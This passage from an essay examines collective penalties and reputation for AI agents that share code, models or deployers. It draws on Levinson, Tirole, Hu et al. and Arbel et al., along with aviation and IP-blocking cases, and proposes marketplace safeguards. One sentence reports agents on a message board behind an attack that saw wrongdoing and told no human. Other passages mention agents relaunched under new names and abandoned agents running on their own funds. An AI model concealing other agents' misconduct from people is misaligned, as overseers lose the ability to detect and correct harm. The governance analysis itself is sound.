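The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made a different case for collective sanctions in 2003. A group may be the right target even if most of its members did nothing wrong, because those members are well placed to identify, watch and control the ones who do wrong. The threat of a shared penalty gives them a reason to do so.

People have used collective penalties for a long time. Lanni (2017) argues in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* that the Athenians saw them mainly as a deterrent rather than an expression of collective guilt.

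Levinson's argument fits the manufacturer, which is well placed to control both A and D. It can read their logs, change their instructions and switch them off. C's owner can do none of this to A, and may not know that A exists. Penalising everyone who uses the shared model would make a thousand users responsible for policing agents they can't observe. They could switch to another model or press the maker to fix this one, but penalising the maker would pressure it more directly.

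Agents that work side by side can watch each other. Those on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack did, but none of them told a human. A collective penalty probably would not have changed that, because when a whole group is penalised for any offence that is discovered, its members have a reason to hide offences as well as to prevent them.

### Newcomers who suffer for their predecessors

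Customers may judge an agent by its group simply because they know too little about the agent. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains that a group's reputation matters when people can see some, but not all, of each member's past conduct. The reputation would be irrelevant if everyone could see all of it, and members would have no reason to protect the reputation if nobody could see any.

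Suppose 30% of the agents in a market are always honest, 10% always cheat, and 60% do whatever pays best. Each month, new agents replace a tenth of those in the market. If an agent has ever cheated, a customer has a 50% chance of finding out. When the 60% behave honestly, an agent with no known offence has a 94% chance of being honest. When they cheat, that chance is only 44%. Customers may then give every agent only minor jobs, so honesty earns nothing and cheating can sustain itself, just as honest behaviour can in the first case.

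Tirole shows that one bad period can move a group permanently from the good pattern to the bad one.

1. An unusually large temptation leads every member to cheat once.
2. Those members now have tainted records, so they have less to lose by cheating again.
3. Customers, who can't tell new members from old ones, distrust all of them.
4. If the distrust lasts long enough, new members gain more by cheating than by waiting for trust to return.
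5. The next newcomers face the same choice, even after the original offenders have left.

A short crackdown doesn't help in this model, because cheating resumes as soon as the crackdown ends. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) extends the model to changing conditions and also finds that an improvement may not rescue a group with a bad reputation. Levin links the result to statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges applicants by their group's averages, and shows how this can persist.

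Tirole's work explains how group reputations arise, and it also gives a reason to avoid lasting group penalties. If customers will distrust C for years whatever it does, its owner has less reason to pay for tests. In Tirole's model, a group stays trapped in a bad reputation because customers can't tell new members from old ones. A dated record of each agent's version, tests and failures would help customers tell them apart.

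Tirole also considers groups that can expel members. A car buyer never learns who assembled the car, but the employer can identify and dismiss a careless worker, so each worker has a reason to protect the brand. A's manufacturer can likewise retire it, and a model's provider can cut off a customer, but the companies that rent the model cannot remove each other.

### Can a penalty change an agent's behaviour?

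All these theories assume that somebody will respond to a penalty. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that language-model agents won't. In their account, reputation works because one lasting individual builds up a record, suffers when that record worsens and so behaves better. They list eight conditions for this, including a persistent identity, consistent behaviour, memory and sensitivity to sanctions.

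Agents don't meet these conditions, for four reasons. A deployer can replace an agent's parts one at a time. A new prompt can change how it behaves. Its weights don't change while it works and someone can wipe its memory, so it learns nothing lasting from a penalty. Copying it costs almost nothing. Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has several distinct identity states. Courts have never settled how to hold such a person responsible for what one of those states did.

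An agent's reputation is also easy to manipulate. A deployer can put a cheaper model behind a trusted name, or relaunch an agent with a bad reputation under a new name. An impostor can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from the original's reputation. If a silent update has replaced A's model, A's record may be a poor guide to A's behaviour, let alone C's.

The argument is convincing against punishing agents themselves. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI systems, even though they recognised that punishment would neither deter the systems nor work as retribution. The argument is weaker against using records as evidence. Because exact copies behave so much alike, a failure by one is stronger evidence about the others than a person's crime is about a sibling. A record for a particular version can be useful even if the agent is indifferent to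 it.

Hu and colleagues also overstate one result when they write that cooperation "collapses" if new names are freely available. Friedman and Resnick found that most cooperation survives, but in a way that disadvantages newcomers.

The usual reply is to penalise the deployer, which remembers its losses and can change what it does. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they neither understood nor controlled. At the extreme, an abandoned agent that keeps running on money in its own account has no such person. The four purchasing agents all belong to companies, so penalising the deployer works for them.

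Instead of reputation, Hu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, automatic intervention, and a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its exact configuration. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would reset the agent's reputation, which would stop a deployer from quietly swapping the model. But a deployer would also lose a good record by repairing a fault, and could erase a bad one with a trivial edit to the prompt. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled how large a change should trigger a reset.

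### Finding someone to hold liable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic about influencing agents directly. They describe a "thin" identity that links an AI's action to a responsible human, so that a court can find the person who should pay. They think the law will also need a "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart by their goals, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. An agent that pursues a goal will avoid harmful acts if the penalty would set that goal back, whether or not it can suffer.

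A penalty deters harm only if it reaches the agent that did the harm. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that punishing Claude to deter Qwen would be useless. The point also applies to agents that run on the same model but have different goals and owners, since fining one does nothing to deter another.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves in a public register. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant narrower permissions to other AIs.

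Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from this structure. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and the A-corp holds both. Its manager would therefore share control only with AIs it trusts to pursue the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would waste their resources and disappear. Nobody has run an A-corp to test this prediction.

If A were an A-corp, its victims could find its owner and claim against its assets, while C's assets would be safe because they belong to a different company. The arrangement would be less effective if the manufacturer put A and D in separate A-corps and left A's with almost no assets. The manufacturer could then let A's company fail and carry on with D, much as an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. The ownership register would reveal the connection, but a court would still have to decide whether D's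 assets should be used to pay for A's mistake. B's owner would learn nothing about the code from the A-corp, which identifies who owes money but not which part failed.

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents and liable for the harm those agents cause. Arbel and colleagues complain that the bill includes no register of agents, keys or owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company to sue.

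### What group penalties do to the innocent

C's owner can't inspect a rented model's weights or retrain it, so a penalty can't make them more careful about a fault inside it. The penalty might encourage them to choose a better model next time, which is reasonable if a better model was available and they could have known it was better, but otherwise they are just being penalised for bad luck.

The owner's agent may not be related to A at all. Suppose a regulator uses a lineage test that finds 88% of related models and wrongly links 1% of unrelated ones, which are about the rates Zhang and colleagues report for their method based on shared errors. If 50 agents in a market are related to A and 10,000 are not, the test would correctly link 44 agents to A and wrongly link 100, so more than two thirds of the agents it flags would be unrelated to A.

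Companies that use a popular model are also penalised more often. Suppose 1,000 companies use one model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is 63%. If every failure suspends all of them for a week, each company loses about $10,500 a year on average. With an equally reliable model that only ten companies use, the figure is $105. Small companies are more likely to use the popular model, because they can't afford a model of their own or a spare agent on a different one. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by basing suspensions on the failure rate instead of on each failure.

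A company can avoid the $10,500 by not revealing which model it uses. If enough companies do this, the penalties fall on the honest ones, and nobody can warn the companies that stayed silent when a real fault turns up. Group penalties would then leave investigators without the lineage records they need to trace faults.

Penalties for a related agent's failure can also make dishonesty more attractive. Suppose the agent in the deposit example has put down no deposit, and its owner discounts future income by 2% a month. The agent's future fees of $5,000 a month are then worth $250,000 today. Stealing would bring in $50,000, which is $60,000 less $5,000 for a new name and the $5,000 fee it gives up this month, so honesty is the better choice. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a relative's failure will permanently ruin the agent's reputation. The expected value of its future fees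 falls to $37,500, which is less than it would gain by stealing. Few penalties would be that severe, but an agent has less reason to protect any reputation that others can destroy.

### Grounded aircraft and blocked addresses

Aviation regulators often restrict aircraft because a related one failed. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed. Airlines found loose bolts on some of the others, so the suspicion was reasonable. An older model, the 737-900ER, had the same panel design but a long record without this problem, and the FAA only recommended that airlines inspect it.

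The airlines lost money immediately, and passengers lost their flights. Boeing later paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million for its first-quarter losses. Boeing had built the aircraft and delivered it without the bolts that hold the panel in place, so much of the airline's costs ended up with the company at fault. C's owner, by contrast, rents a model on standard terms and might get no compensation.

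In an earlier case, regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The flight-control software was part of the design, so no airline could clear its own aircraft by inspecting them. US airlines had to wait until November 2020 for the FAA to approve Boeing's changes. A fault in a served model could leave C's owner just as dependent on the model's maker, unless C's own code can block the bad payments.

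An internet provider may put thousands of customers behind one address, so a website that blocks the address because of one vandal also blocks the rest. Around New Year 2007, Wikipedia blocked an address that turned out to serve nearly everyone in Qatar, and lifted the block within a day. Innocent users usually get no compensation and may never learn why a site blocked them. Some sites let these users log in, then judge them by their own accounts instead of the shared address.

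In the early 2000s, an anonymous blocklist called SPEWS deliberately listed spammers' innocent neighbours so that they would pressure the internet provider they shared with the spammers. This is an example of Levinson's mechanism. The neighbours could at least complain to their provider, though they had no direct way to contact SPEWS.

Grounding aircraft is much fairer because the regulator has a list of every aircraft, knows which part failed and can say what would clear each one. Agents on a popular model are currently more like customers who share an address. A marketplace that registers its agents' models and code could penalise them more fairly.

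### Safeguards for B, C and D

Suppose all four purchasing agents work through one marketplace, which reimburses victims of fraud. The marketplace requires a person to approve payments to new accounts while it investigates A. On the third day, it traces the failure to A's code, which never compares new bank details with those on file.

| Safeguard | B (same code) | C (same model) | D (same deployer) |
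|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the actual fault | It has the same function | None | None, if the supplier list is correct |
| Notice to the owner | The faulty function and how to repair it | The model version and the forged email, then the all-clear | The account A paid, then the all-clear |
| A test that clears the agent | Its repaired code stops a payment to an unknown account | It queries a varied set of forged emails | Staff confirm the listed accounts by phone |
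| End of the restriction | When the repair passes the test | Day 3 at the latest | Day 3, or when staff have checked the list |
| Compensation | Possibly from the code's supplier | From the marketplace or a shared fund | None |

Shared ancestry was enough to justify the first few days of checks, when nobody knew the cause. Restricting an agent for longer requires evidence that it has the actual fault. If B passes the test before the repair only because its model flags the forged email as suspicious, it will need retesting whenever its owner changes the model.

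The notice has to be specific enough for an owner to act on, but publishing the email could help other fraudsters, so the marketplace should send the notice to owners privately first. It should also tell them how to challenge the link between agents, because C's owner may be able to show that C stopped using the shared model last month.

If nobody tests C, its chance of having the fault is still 20.8% after a week, so an expiry date on the restriction doesn't make C safe. It means the marketplace must find evidence of the fault or let C work normally. That is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes the marketplace can reimburse. For an agent that could cause irreversible harm, the owner should have to show that it is sound before the restriction ends.

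Compensation affects which agents a marketplace chooses to suspend. Suppose again that a faulty agent causes expected losses of $6,000 a day, which the marketplace has to cover, and that suspending an agent costs its owner $1,500.

| Whom the marketplace compensates | It suspends if the chance of a fault exceeds | C, at 20.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | Suspended |
| Owners whose agents prove sound | 20% | Suspended |
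| Every owner whose agent it suspends | 25% | Keeps working |

If a marketplace doesn't have to compensate owners when it suspends their agents, suspensions cost it nothing, so it has a reason to suspend on the slightest suspicion. Compensating every owner makes the marketplace weigh the full cost of a suspension, but it also pays the owners of faulty agents, which gives them less reason to be careful. Compensating only the owners of sound agents seems fairer and leads to only slightly more suspensions than compensating every owner. If the fault turns out to be in a shared part, the part's maker should repay the marketplace, because the maker is best able to prevent the next fault.

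None of these measures requires punishing anyone. B's owner deserves punishment only if they ignore the notice and leave the code unrepaired, and the model's maker only if it hid a fault it knew about. The manufacturer can't claim compensation for the checks on D, because it runs both A and D and chose to put A into service. C's owner would deserve no compensation if they had concealed which model C runs on. Owners who disclose would get warnings, a quick way to clear their agents and some of their money back, which gives them a reason to keep honest lineage records.
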